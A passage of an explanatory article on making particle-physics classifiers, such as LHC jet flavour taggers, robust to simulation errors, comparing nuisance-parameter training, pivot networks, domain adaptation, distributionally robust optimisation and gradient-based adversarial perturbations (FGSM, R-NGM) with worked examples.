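# Adversarial training against errors in simulated training data, with physically realistic perturbations

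## Why a classifier trained on simulation can fail on real data

Adversarial training with physically realistic perturbations is a method for making a classifier less sensitive to errors in its simulated training data. Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions because the correct labels are known only for those. They then apply the classifiers to real measurements, which the simulation never matches exactly. Differences caused by errors or approximations in the simulator are called mismodelling. The method searches for small changes to the simulated inputs (perturbations) that make the classifier fail, and keeps those that could plausibly result from simulator errors. It then trains the classifier on the changed inputs with their correct labels. The search is called an attack, a term from computer vision, although there is no real attacker in this setting.

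Most of this work concerns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN. The running example below is flavour tagging, one of the tasks there.

### Flavour tagging and its labels

A quark or gluon knocked out of a proton cannot travel on its own, so it turns into a jet, a spray of particles flying in roughly the same direction. Flavour tagging classifies jets as bottom, charm or light (everything else), according to the kind of quark or gluon that started them. ATLAS and CMS, the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC, need it for many studies, including any study of Higgs bosons that decay to bottom quarks.

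Tagging works mainly because a hadron (a bound state of quarks) that contains a bottom quark lives for about 1.5 picoseconds, long enough to fly a few millimetres to centimetres before it decays. The tracks of its decay products therefore miss the collision point by a measurable distance, and several of them may meet at a secondary vertex, the place where the hadron decayed. Charm hadrons also travel before decaying, but over shorter distances. A tagger takes these track displacements and vertices as inputs, together with the jet's momentum and direction. Leptons also help. De Moor (2024), in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, reports that about 20% of bottom hadrons decay to an electron or muon.

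The current ATLAS tagger, GN2, is a transformer network that takes a jet's kinematics and up to 40 tracks as input. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS*, trained it on roughly 260 million simulated jets. Its outputs are combined into one score per jet, and analysts call a jet "b-tagged" if the score exceeds a threshold. The share of bottom jets that pass is the efficiency, or true positive rate, and the share of other jets that pass is the false positive rate. Plotting one rate against the other for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, measures the tagger's overall performance. The AUC equals the probability that a random bottom jet scores higher than a random other jet, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

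The labels come from the simulator's record of what it generated. ATLAS labels a simulated jet as bottom if a bottom hadron with at least 5 GeV of momentum transverse to the beam lies close to the jet's axis. If there is none, it looks for a charm hadron or a tau lepton, and it labels the jet as light if it finds neither. A real detector measures tracks and energy deposits, so there is no record of which quark started a given jet. Physicists can select real samples that are rich in bottom jets, but this gives them only the proportion of bottom jets in the sample, not a label for each jet.

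### What each stage of the simulation can get wrong

No one can calculate a proton collision exactly, so simulators split it into stages and approximate each one. *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (van Beekveld, Bothmann and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages in detail.

The simulation starts with the hard collision, in which two constituents of the protons scatter off each other. Quantum field theory gives the probabilities as a series, which physicists cut off after a few terms. Practical calculations handle fewer than ten outgoing quarks and gluons, but a complete description would need hundreds. Errors in this step change the number of jets in an event and their energies.

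The parton shower adds the missing quarks and gluons by repeatedly splitting the existing ones. Each split depends only on the current state, so the shower neglects most correlations between particles that are not parent and child. A tagger can therefore be trained on jets with the wrong number of tracks or the wrong angular spread.

Physicists have no first-principles calculation of hadronisation, the step from quarks and gluons to hadrons, so simulators use models with free parameters. The predictions of these models can be very inaccurate. Models adjusted to decays of the Z boson predict too few strange hadrons for proton collisions, and the measured fraction of hadrons with several strange quarks can be up to ten times higher than predicted. This error affects tagging because some strange hadrons also decay in flight, leaving a displaced vertex in a light jet. Physicists tune the free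 parameters to data, but no single setting has yet described all the data.

The last stage simulates the detector response. Software tracks each particle through the magnetic field and the material, then imitates the electronics. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) lists a misaligned detector and a miscalibrated calorimeter (the part that measures energy) as typical imperfections. Van Beekveld and colleagues regard this stage as better constrained than the earlier ones, since engineers know the detector's design and can test its parts in particle beams.

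One way to estimate how much errors in simulation affect a classifier is to evaluate the same network on the output of different simulators. Barnard, Dawe and colleagues (2016), in *Parton Shower Uncertainties in Jet Substructure Analyses with Deep Neural Networks*, did this for networks that recognise jets from W bosons, and found differences of up to 50% in background rejection at the same signal efficiency. GN2 does much better. Its efficiency changes by 1–2% for bottom jets and by up to about 10% for charm jets, no worse overall than for its simpler predecessor. More powerful taggers are not generally safe, though. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, compared several networks that recognise jets from top quarks, and the best performers had the largest uncertainties. Such comparisons also measure only the differences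 between approximations, and real data may lie outside the range they span.

### How experiments check and correct

Physicists usually check simulation against measurement in control regions, which are parts of the data with little signal and well-understood processes. Comparing the two there does not bias the search itself, as Nachman and Shimmin (2019) explain in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*. Physicists mostly compare marginal distributions, which are histograms of one input variable at a time over the whole sample. According to Stein and colleagues, these typically agree to within 10–20% for tagging inputs. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) adds that analysts also check linear correlations between pairs of inputs, and perhaps a few two-dimensional distributions, but rarely go further.

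Correcting every mismodelled input would be impractical, so the experiments measure the tagger's output instead. They divide its efficiency in real data by its efficiency in simulation to get a scale factor. If 70% of simulated bottom jets pass but 67% of real ones do, the scale factor is 0.96, and analysts weight the simulated events accordingly. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) calls this method the gold standard for quantifying uncertainty in jet tagging.

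The measurement needs a sample of real jets whose flavour is known without using the tagger. Top quarks provide one because they almost always decay to a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W often produces a charm quark. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events*, selected events with a pair of top quarks, worked out from the kinematics which jet was which, and measured GN2 on both flavours. For the tightest selection, the scale factors were 0.92–0.98 for bottom jets and 1.07–1.74 for charm jets, depending on the jet's momentum. Real charm jets pass this selection more often than simulated ones, although the uncertainties on the charm scale factors are large (12–32%).

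Much of the uncertainty on a scale factor is systematic, meaning it comes from possible errors in the method or model, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. Analysts estimate it by repeating the measurement with a changed simulation, because the correction for mismodelling itself depends on the simulation. In the ATLAS measurement, the largest effect came from swapping the shower and hadronisation model, which moved the bottom-jet scale factors by up to 26%.

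Scale factors have other limits. They are averages over many jets, and analysts apply values measured in top-quark events to other processes, assuming that the process makes no difference. They also correct the predicted number of tagged jets without restoring any separating power that the tagger has lost on real data. Measuring them requires real examples of the signal, which exist for flavour tagging but not for a classifier meant to pick out a hypothetical new particle.

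### A mismodelling that marginal distributions cannot show

Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* that this routine relies on an unstated assumption that the classifier will behave reliably on all its inputs jointly if the checked distributions agree. This assumption can fail with only two variables.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two inputs that each follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is +0.5 in simulated bottom jets and −0.5 in real ones. In light jets they are independent in both simulation and reality. Each input on its own therefore has the same distribution for both flavours, in simulation and in reality, so comparing histograms of $x_1$ or $x_2$ cannot reveal the simulation's error, however much data is used.

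Now take a classifier that tags a jet as bottom when the product $x_1x_2$ is positive. For two such Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, the probability of a positive product is

$$P(x_1x_2>0)=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

This gives 2/3 for simulated bottom jets, 1/2 for light jets and 1/3 for real bottom jets. The real bottom-jet efficiency is half of what the simulation predicts (a scale factor of 0.5), and real light jets pass more often than real bottom jets. With the product as the score, the AUC is about 0.63 in simulation and 0.37 on real data, which is worse than random guessing.

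A check of pairwise correlations would catch this in bottom jets, but not in a control region of light jets, where simulation and data would agree perfectly. Other versions of the error escape pairwise checks altogether. For example, three inputs could have independent Gaussian magnitudes and random signs, with the product of the signs always positive for simulated bottom jets and always negative for real ones. Any two of the inputs are independent in both samples, so all the one- and two-dimensional distributions agree. A classifier that tags a jet as bottom when $x_1x_2x_3$ is positive would find every simulated bottom jet and miss every real one.

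These examples are contrived, and no one expects a simulator to get the sign of a strong correlation wrong. But a real tagger has far more than three inputs, and researchers have since constructed harmful perturbations of simulated jets that pass realistic validation.

### The problem as a formula

Training needs a number that says how wrong the classifier is on one event. This is the loss, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy,

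$$L(\theta,x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs, $y$ for the true label, $\theta$ for the classifier's adjustable parameters and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability it assigns to the true label. A tagger that gives the correct flavour a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.3. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss over the simulated sample small.

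The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, holds $\theta$ fixed and gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value changes. If every input may shift by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ (the attack size), then to first order the loss can rise by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The sum has one term per input, so shifts that are each too small to notice can add up. The tagger Stein and colleagues studied has 184 inputs.

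Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss of each event with the largest loss that an allowed perturbation can reach:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations of the event $x$, and the maximum is the current classifier's loss under the worst of them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over the simulated events, and the minimum is taken over the classifier's parameters. If $\Delta(x)$ contains only zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

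A worst case is a pessimistic approximation of a simulator's errors. *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training: exploring the loss surface* (2023) describes as unrealistic the assumption that mismodelling would shift inputs only in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The formula also treats events one at a time, although marginal distributions and correlations are properties of the whole sample. A related approach, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss under the worst distribution near the simulated one, but Bechtle and colleagues note that its usual forms allow distributions that a routine control plot would expose.

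We still have to carry out the inner maximisation and decide what belongs in $\Delta(x)$. A neural network's loss is a complicated function of its inputs, so we have to search for the maximum approximately. The choice of $\Delta(x)$ is a question of physics. In the two-variable example, turning the simulated bottom jets into the real ones requires moving each input by at least about half a standard deviation (root mean square). Stein and colleagues trained against shifts of 0.01 standard deviations, which would be too small to cover the error in this example. But a set that allowed every input of every jet to move by half a standard deviation would also contain a great many changes that no simulator would produce.

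## Deciding whether adversarial perturbations are the right tool

A search for worst-case perturbations needs only a nominal simulation and some limits on how wrong it could be. Physicists often have more information than that, such as real data to compare with or knowledge of which quantity in the simulator is uncertain. Methods that use this information are worth considering first, because they target errors that plausibly exist, while a worst-case search targets whichever allowed error would do the most damage.

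### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Several of these other methods also have "adversarial" in their names, but the word has two meanings. In one, a second network learns during training to extract some unwanted information from the classifier, while the classifier learns to remove that information. The simulated events stay unchanged. In the other, an attack changes the events so that the classifier fails, without a second network. Both lead to a min-max formula, but the maximum is over the second network's weights in the first case and over the changes to an event in the second.

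The phrase "adversarial training" is ambiguous. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) uses it for training with a competing network, while Stein and colleagues use it for training on perturbed inputs.

### Errors with a known source

A nuisance parameter, $z$, is an uncertain quantity that affects the data but is not what the analysis sets out to measure. The energy scale of a calorimeter is one example. In the two-variable example above, $z$ would be the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the simulator can produce events at several values of $z$, the simplest option is to train on all of them together, which minimises the loss averaged over $z$:

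$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid z}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

With enough data, the score for signal ($S$) against background ($B$) approaches

$$s(x)=\frac{\langle p(x\mid z,S)\rangle_z}{\langle p(x\mid z,S)\rangle_z+\langle p(x\mid z,B)\rangle_z},$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the chosen values of $z$. The classifier has no information about which value applies, so it learns a compromise. Nothing in this loss prevents the scores from shifting when $z$ changes.

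Analysts can instead give the classifier $z$ as an extra input. The loss becomes $L(\theta,(x,z),y)$, and the score approaches the best one for each value of $z$:

$$s(x,z)=\frac{p(x\mid z,S)}{p(x\mid z,S)+p(x\mid z,B)}.$$

No one knows the true $z$ of the real data, so analysts leave it free in the final fit. For each trial value, they recompute the scores of all real and simulated events and compare the two histograms. The fit finds the combination of $z$ and signal rate that best describes the data.

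Ghosh and colleagues first tested a classifier that takes $z$ as an input on two clusters of points in a plane, where changing $z$ rotates both clusters around the origin. Given the correct $z$, it had an AUC of 0.978 at both $z=\pi/4$ and $z=\pi/2$. A classifier trained only at $z=\pi/4$ had an AUC of 0.978 there and 0.924 at $z=\pi/2$. They then tested the method on simulated Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons, with 29 inputs and the tau energy scale as $z$. They trained the classifier on 24 values of the scale between 0.7 and 1.4 times nominal and tested it at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. It measured the signal rate with ideal precision at all three, while a classifier trained only at the nominal scale was less precise at 0.8 and 1.1. This test favours the method, though, because the mock data contained no error except the one in $z$ and came from the same simulated events as the histograms used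 to fit them.

A different approach is to penalise the classifier if its score depends on $z$. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, add a second network that sees only the classifier's score and learns to predict $z$ from it. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta_f}\max_{\theta_r}\;\big[L_f(\theta_f)-\lambda L_r(\theta_f,\theta_r)\big],$$

where $L_f$ is the classifier's cross-entropy and $L_r$ is the second network's loss, the average of $-\log p_{\theta_r}(z\mid s)$. The two networks take turns. The second network takes several steps that lower $L_r$, and then the classifier takes a step that lowers $L_f$ while raising $L_r$. If the second network can do no better than guess, the score carries no information about $z$, and statisticians call such a quantity a pivot. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for this independence.

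Louppe and colleagues prove that if some classifier is both optimal and independent of $z$, solving the min-max problem gives such a classifier, but usually none exists. In the example with rotating clusters, half a turn would swap signal and background, so a score that did not depend on the rotation could not separate them at all.

A partial penalty can still help. Louppe and colleagues distinguished jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets, with $z$ recording whether other proton collisions overlapped with the event (none, or 50 on average). They measured success by the expected significance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a signal would stand out once systematic uncertainty is included. It peaked at 7 whether the classifier was trained without overlapping collisions or on the mixture. Adding the second network with $\lambda=10$ raised the peak to about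 7.8, but at $\lambda=500$ it fell because the classifier had lost too much accuracy.

The choice depends on how analysts will use the score. Giving the classifier $z$ as an input preserves the most information and suits an analysis that fits $z$ itself, but Louppe and colleagues point out that such classifiers take a lot of resources to build and evaluate. For a simple selection above a threshold, Ghosh and colleagues accept that reducing the dependence on $z$ can be better if the uncertainty is large, although they warn that this can hide a real uncertainty. Flavour tagging is closer to this second case because many analyses share one score and a few thresholds. None of these methods gives any assurance about errors that no one thought to vary.

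### Errors that appear in unlabelled real data

Real jets have no flavour labels, but they do show how real inputs differ from simulated ones. Domain adaptation uses them to steer the classifier away from features that differ. The standard version comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. The first layers of the network turn the inputs into internal features, which go to two outputs. One output predicts the class and trains on labelled simulation only. The other predicts whether the event is simulated or real, and trains on both. The objective is

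$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\max_{\theta_d}\;\big[L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)\big],$$

with $\theta_f$ for the shared layers, $\theta_y$ for the class output and $\theta_d$ for the domain output.

A gradient reversal layer between the shared layers and the domain output makes this easy to train. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. The domain output therefore gets better at distinguishing simulated from real data, while the shared layers change to make this harder. Louppe and colleagues describe domain adaptation as the case of their method in which $z$ takes only two values, simulated and real.

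In the two-variable example, suppose bottom jets are equally common in both samples. The product $x_1x_2$ is more often positive in simulation and more often negative in real data, so gradient reversal would suppress its sign. The magnitudes $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ have the same joint distribution in both samples, and this distribution differs slightly between bottom and light jets. A classifier that used only the magnitudes would be weak, but its AUC on real data would be a little above 0.5 instead of 0.37.

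*Domain Adaptation for Flavour Tagging at LHCb* (Bunse and Führing, 2025) explicitly states the assumption that each jet type has the same share in simulated and real data. This assumption matters even when the simulation is perfect. If half the simulated jets were bottom jets but only a tenth of the real ones were, a domain output that predicted "simulated" for every bottom jet and "real" for every other jet would be right 70% of the time. Gradient reversal would then remove the information that identifies bottom jets.

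### How well domain adaptation has worked

CMS uses gradient reversal in its algorithm for identifying tau leptons that decay to hadrons, described in *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (CMS Collaboration, 2025). The previous version disagreed with real data most at high scores, where the sample is purest. CMS could not trace the disagreement to particular inputs because the mismodelling involved many of them jointly. It first trained the new version on about 100 million simulated candidates, then continued training with an added domain output. The domain output was trained only on events from a control region, where about 76% of the candidates were genuine taus. Real and simulated events in that region passed the same selection, which keeps the proportion of each class similar in the two samples.

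In the control region and data-taking year that CMS had used for training, the difference between data and simulation in the highest-score bin fell from 17.4% to 0.9%. In data from 2022, taken at a higher collision energy, agreement improved in the top bins but differences remained. The new version was slightly worse at rejecting electrons and muons in part of the momentum range, probably because domain adaptation had suppressed useful but poorly simulated features.

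A study of neutrino events shows how the benefit varies with the type of error. Babicz, Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial methods to reduce simulation bias in neutrino interaction event filtering*, worked with simulations of ICARUS, a liquid-argon detector at Fermilab. Their network separates neutrino events from cosmic rays using the light that reaches the detector's sensors. For mock data they added random noise to the sensors, either with the same probability for all of them or with a different probability for each, drawn between zero and a maximum. With 10% uniform noise, domain adaptation raised the share of neutrino events kept from 66.4% to 88.8%, but the share of cosmic rays rejected fell from 79.0% to 71.0%. Part of the gain was therefore equivalent to a looser threshold. The fairer comparison adjusts each threshold so that the network rejects 75% of cosmic rays:

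| Noise in the mock data | Neutrino events kept, nominal training | Neutrino events kept, domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2% | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| Uniform, 5% | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Uniform, 10% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Varying by sensor, up to 2% | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| Varying by sensor, up to 5% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Varying by sensor, up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.1% |

The gain was largest for the strongest noise, and sensor-dependent noise of up to 5% showed no gain. Domain adaptation lowered performance on the original simulation by less than one percentage point. ICARUS can also record cosmic rays while the neutrino beam is off, which would provide real events with known labels. When Babicz and colleagues labelled half the cosmic rays in the mock data, the result for sensor-dependent noise of up to 5% rose to 93.7%, but the result for 2% uniform noise fell to 89.6%, below that of the nominal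 network.

The evidence from flavour tagging is less encouraging so far. At LHCb, another LHC experiment, flavour tagging is a different task from jet tagging. It means deciding whether a B meson contained a bottom quark or antiquark at production. *Interaction-Aware and Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Inclusive Flavour Tagging* (Führing, 2025) reports a 10% gain in statistical power from a tagger that combines a transformer with gradient reversal, compared with an older network design. Preliminary results from Bunse and Führing a few months earlier suggest that the gain comes from the transformer. They measured tagging power, the fraction of events that would give the same statistical precision if tagged perfectly. Switching to the transformer without gradient reversal raised tagging power from 5.1% to 5.6%, which is already a 10% gain. Adding gradient reversal lowered the transformer's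 tagging power to 5.5% and left the older design's at 5.1%, even though it made real and simulated events harder to tell apart in the older design (the domain output's accuracy fell from 75% to 69%). Bunse and Führing had trouble balancing the two losses, and later versions may do better.

Domain adaptation also prepares a classifier only for the differences present in the unlabelled sample. Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAdversaries*, tested this with about 35,000 simulated images of spiral, elliptical and merging galaxies. The labelled images had the noise level of ten years of telescope observations, and the unlabelled ones that of a single year. They used no second network. Instead they added a penalty to the cross-entropy, the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between the internal features of the two samples:

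$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\big[\mathbb{E}\,k(h,h')+\mathbb{E}\,k(g,g')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h,g)\big].$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the features of two random low-noise images, $g$ and $g'$ are the features of two random noisy images, and $k$ is a similarity that is close to 1 for nearby features and close to 0 for distant ones. The penalty is zero when the two feature distributions match.

Domain adaptation raised accuracy on the noisy images from 43% to 66% for the larger of two networks and from 48% to 57% for the smaller. These figures come from a single random seed, so it is unclear how much they would vary between training runs. Ćiprijanović and colleagues then attacked the larger network by changing one pixel in each low-noise image, to imitate processing errors such as dead pixels and cosmic-ray hits. The attack needed more steps after domain adaptation, but it still changed the predicted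 class of 136 out of 150 images. The unlabelled sample contained no errors of this kind. Ćiprijanović and colleagues also advise against the domain adaptation penalty when one sample contains a class that the other lacks, because it aligns whole distributions without regard to class.

### Errors with no known source and no matching real data

The LHC experiments have plenty of unlabelled data, but domain adaptation may not always be possible, because the unlabelled data have to resemble the data that the classifier will be used on. Bechtle and colleagues argue that the region where an analysis looks for its signal may suffer from different errors than the control regions, and that some sources of error may have been overlooked or be entirely unknown.

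The min-max formula for adversarial perturbations, given in the previous section, requires neither a nuisance parameter nor real data. The knowledge that the other methods take from variations or measurements must instead come from the set of allowed perturbations, $\Delta(x)$.

Distributionally robust optimisation also guards against unknown errors, but it places the limit on the whole sample. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the family of distributions it considers the ambiguity set, $\mathcal{U}$. Training a classifier then means solving

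$$\min_\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that results from moving each event by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst one moves each event to its own worst point, and the formula becomes adversarial training. Other choices of $\mathcal{U}$ behave differently. A limit on the average movement lets a few events move a long way while the rest stay put. Another common choice only reweights events. If the weights average 1 and differ from 1 by at most $r$ (root mean square), the worst average loss is

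$$\mathbb{E}[L]+r\,\sigma(L),$$

where $\sigma(L)$ is the standard deviation of the loss over the nominal sample, provided that no weight becomes negative. Weights that vary by 10% therefore add a tenth of a standard deviation. This guards against a simulator that produces some kinds of jet too rarely, but it cannot represent a jet that the simulator never produces.

Limiting how much the sample as a whole can change is closer to how physicists validate simulation, but the usual ambiguity sets include distributions that control regions rule out. Perturbing individual events has the same problem unless the search is constrained to pass control-region checks.

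Analysts can combine these methods, for instance by training on the known variations and then searching for perturbations that go beyond them. The best starting point depends on what they know and what data they have:

| What is known about the mismodelling | Data available | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its source, which the final fit can include as a parameter | Simulation at several values | Parameter as an input | High cost, and no protection against other errors |
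| Its source, but the analysis needs one fixed score | Simulation at several values | Training on the variations | A compromise score that still shifts with the parameter |
| Its source, and the score should not depend on it | Simulation at several values | Pivot network | Lost separating power, or a hidden uncertainty |
| Not its source, but it appears in real data | Labelled simulation and unlabelled real data with similar class shares | Domain adaptation | Removal of useful features, and little protection under new conditions |
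| Only how far the whole sample could be off | Labelled nominal simulation | Distributionally robust optimisation | Protection against distributions that control regions exclude |
| Only how far individual inputs could be off | Labelled nominal simulation | Adversarial perturbations | Limits that miss the real error or allow impossible ones |

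## Searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most

To carry out the inner maximisation in the min-max formula, we need the allowed change to a jet that raises the classifier's loss most. Trying every change is impossible. Even if each of 184 inputs could only go up or down by a fixed amount, there would be $2^{184}$ combinations. The methods below use the input gradient to choose a direction instead. (A later section covers another option, which is to train a second network to produce the perturbations.)

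Most of the computation in such a search comes from forward-backward passes. The forward pass runs a jet through the network and computes the loss, and the backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient. An ordinary training step takes one forward-backward pass per jet, so a search that adds one more roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### One-step searches from a linearised loss

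Let $g=\nabla_xL$ be the input gradient at the nominal jet. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i.$$

In this approximation, the best change depends only on $g$ and on how we limit $\delta$.

Suppose first that every input may move by up to $\varepsilon$. We can then maximise each term of the sum separately, by moving each input the full distance in the direction that raises the loss:

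$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i).$$

To first order, this perturbation raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, the rise given in the first section. This method is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived it in this way. It uses only the sign of each gradient component.

Now suppose that the limit applies to the total length of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $\sum_ig_i\delta_i$ is at most $\lVert g\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and it reaches this value only if $\delta$ points along $g$. The best step is therefore

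$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g\rVert_2},$$

and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. De Moor introduced this step to jet tagging as the rectified normed gradient method (R-NGM). The formula itself is older, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it under the name "Fast Gradient $L_2$". According to Sarkar (2024), in *UParT*, CMS uses R-NGM to train UParT, a transformer that tags jets in the current data-taking period.

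Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove a general result that covers both steps. Different limits on the shifts give different steps. For example, if the sum of the absolute shifts may not exceed $\varepsilon$, the best step shifts only the input with the largest gradient, by the full $\varepsilon$.

FGSM and R-NGM follow the same procedure:

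1. Run the jet through the classifier and compute the loss for its correct label.
2. Work backwards through the network, with its weights fixed, to get $g$.
3. Turn $g$ into a shift with the formula above and add it to the inputs.

Each therefore costs one forward-backward pass.

### A three-input example

Take a logistic classifier that gives a jet the bottom probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=2x_1+x_2+0.02x_3.$$

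All three inputs are standardised, meaning that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first is a strong input, the second is middling and the third is nearly useless. For a bottom jet with $x=(0.4,\,0.2,\,0)$, $z$ is 1, $p$ is 0.731 and the loss is $-\log 0.731=0.313$. The gradient is

$$g=-(1-p)\,(2,\;1,\;0.02)=(-0.538,\;-0.269,\;-0.0054),$$

so any attack will lower all three inputs.

FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.1$ moves each input by $-0.1$. This lowers $z$ by $0.1\times(2+1+0.02)=0.302$ and raises the loss to 0.404. R-NGM uses the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{2^2+1^2+0.02^2}=2.236$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the strong input moves by $-0.1\times2/2.236=-0.089$, and the other two move in proportion to their weights. This lowers $z$ by 0.224 and raises the loss to 0.378.

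| Attack | Shift of strong input | Shift of middling input | Shift of nearly useless input | Total length | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 0.173 | 0.091 |
| R-NGM, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | −0.089 | −0.045 | −0.001 | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| R-NGM, $\varepsilon=0.173$ | −0.155 | −0.077 | −0.002 | 0.173 | 0.120 |

FGSM moves the nearly useless input as far as the strong one, although this contributes only 0.002 of the 0.302 drop in $z$. If a tagger had many such inputs, FGSM would shift all of their histograms, making the perturbation easier to spot in control plots while barely changing the score. R-NGM hardly moves the nearly useless input.

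At the same $\varepsilon$, FGSM raises the loss more than R-NGM, but its perturbation is longer. When both perturbations have the same total length, R-NGM raises the loss more, but it moves the strong input by 0.155, which exceeds the FGSM limit. Neither attack is stronger in general, because each is the best step under its own limit.

The linear approximation gives increases of 0.081 for FGSM and 0.060 for R-NGM at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The true increases are larger because the cross-entropy gets steeper as $z$ falls. Both steps are still exactly optimal here, since the loss depends on the inputs only through $z$ and each step lowers $z$ as far as its limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues note this optimality for FGSM. They attacked a logistic classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An FGSM step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6%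 to 99%.

The factor $1-p$ drops out of both steps, so a jet the classifier is sure about moves as far as one it is unsure about. Every bottom jet in this example gets the same shift, but in a deep network the gradient varies from jet to jet, so the shifts vary too.

### Why many inputs make a network easier to fool

The FGSM shifts all push the score the same way, so their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have an average size of $m$. An FGSM step changes this sum by $\varepsilon mn$, which can be large even if $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

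This would make the effect proportional to the number of inputs $n$, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, of typical size $1/\sqrt n$, to keep the signals inside the network at a constant scale. The effect of FGSM then grows as $\sqrt n$. They prove this for most standard feedforward networks before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened with stronger regularisation.

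As a rough illustration, a weighted sum of 184 independent standardised inputs with weights of $\pm1/\sqrt{184}$ has a standard deviation of 1. If every input moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by 0.01. FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.01$ changes it by $0.01\times\sqrt{184}\approx0.136$, nearly 14 times as much. With three inputs, FGSM would change the sum by only 0.017.

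Randomly smearing the inputs is therefore a poor substitute for searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with each pixel randomly shifted by $\pm0.25$, and it still misclassified 86% of the digits that FGSM had perturbed, compared with 89% for a network trained without the shifts.

The number of inputs also matters when comparing attack sizes. Stein and colleagues trained with an FGSM step of 0.01, which has a total length of about 0.136 if all 184 inputs of their tagger move. An R-NGM step with $\varepsilon=0.01$ has a total length of 0.01, a root mean square shift of only 0.0007 per input.

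FGSM searches a box, although De Moor describes the region as a ball of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs. The ball encloses the box and touches it only at the corners. The best first-order step within the ball would be an R-NGM step of length $\varepsilon\sqrt N$.

### Inputs with different spreads

A tagger's inputs are quantities of different kinds, and De Moor objects that an FGSM step treats them all alike. A shift of $\varepsilon$ in a track's displacement does not mean the same as a shift of $\varepsilon$ in its angle to the jet axis. De Moor's first solution was the normed gradient method (NGM), which multiplies each input's shift by its spread $s_i$:

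$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,s_i\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

The spread is the standard deviation of the central 90% of the input's values, which keeps long tails from inflating it. De Moor measured the spreads once, before training, on about 5% of the training data. NGM therefore needs one pass per jet, like FGSM and R-NGM.

The natural limit to go with this idea measures each shift in units of the input's spread:

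$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\delta_i}{s_i}\right)^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

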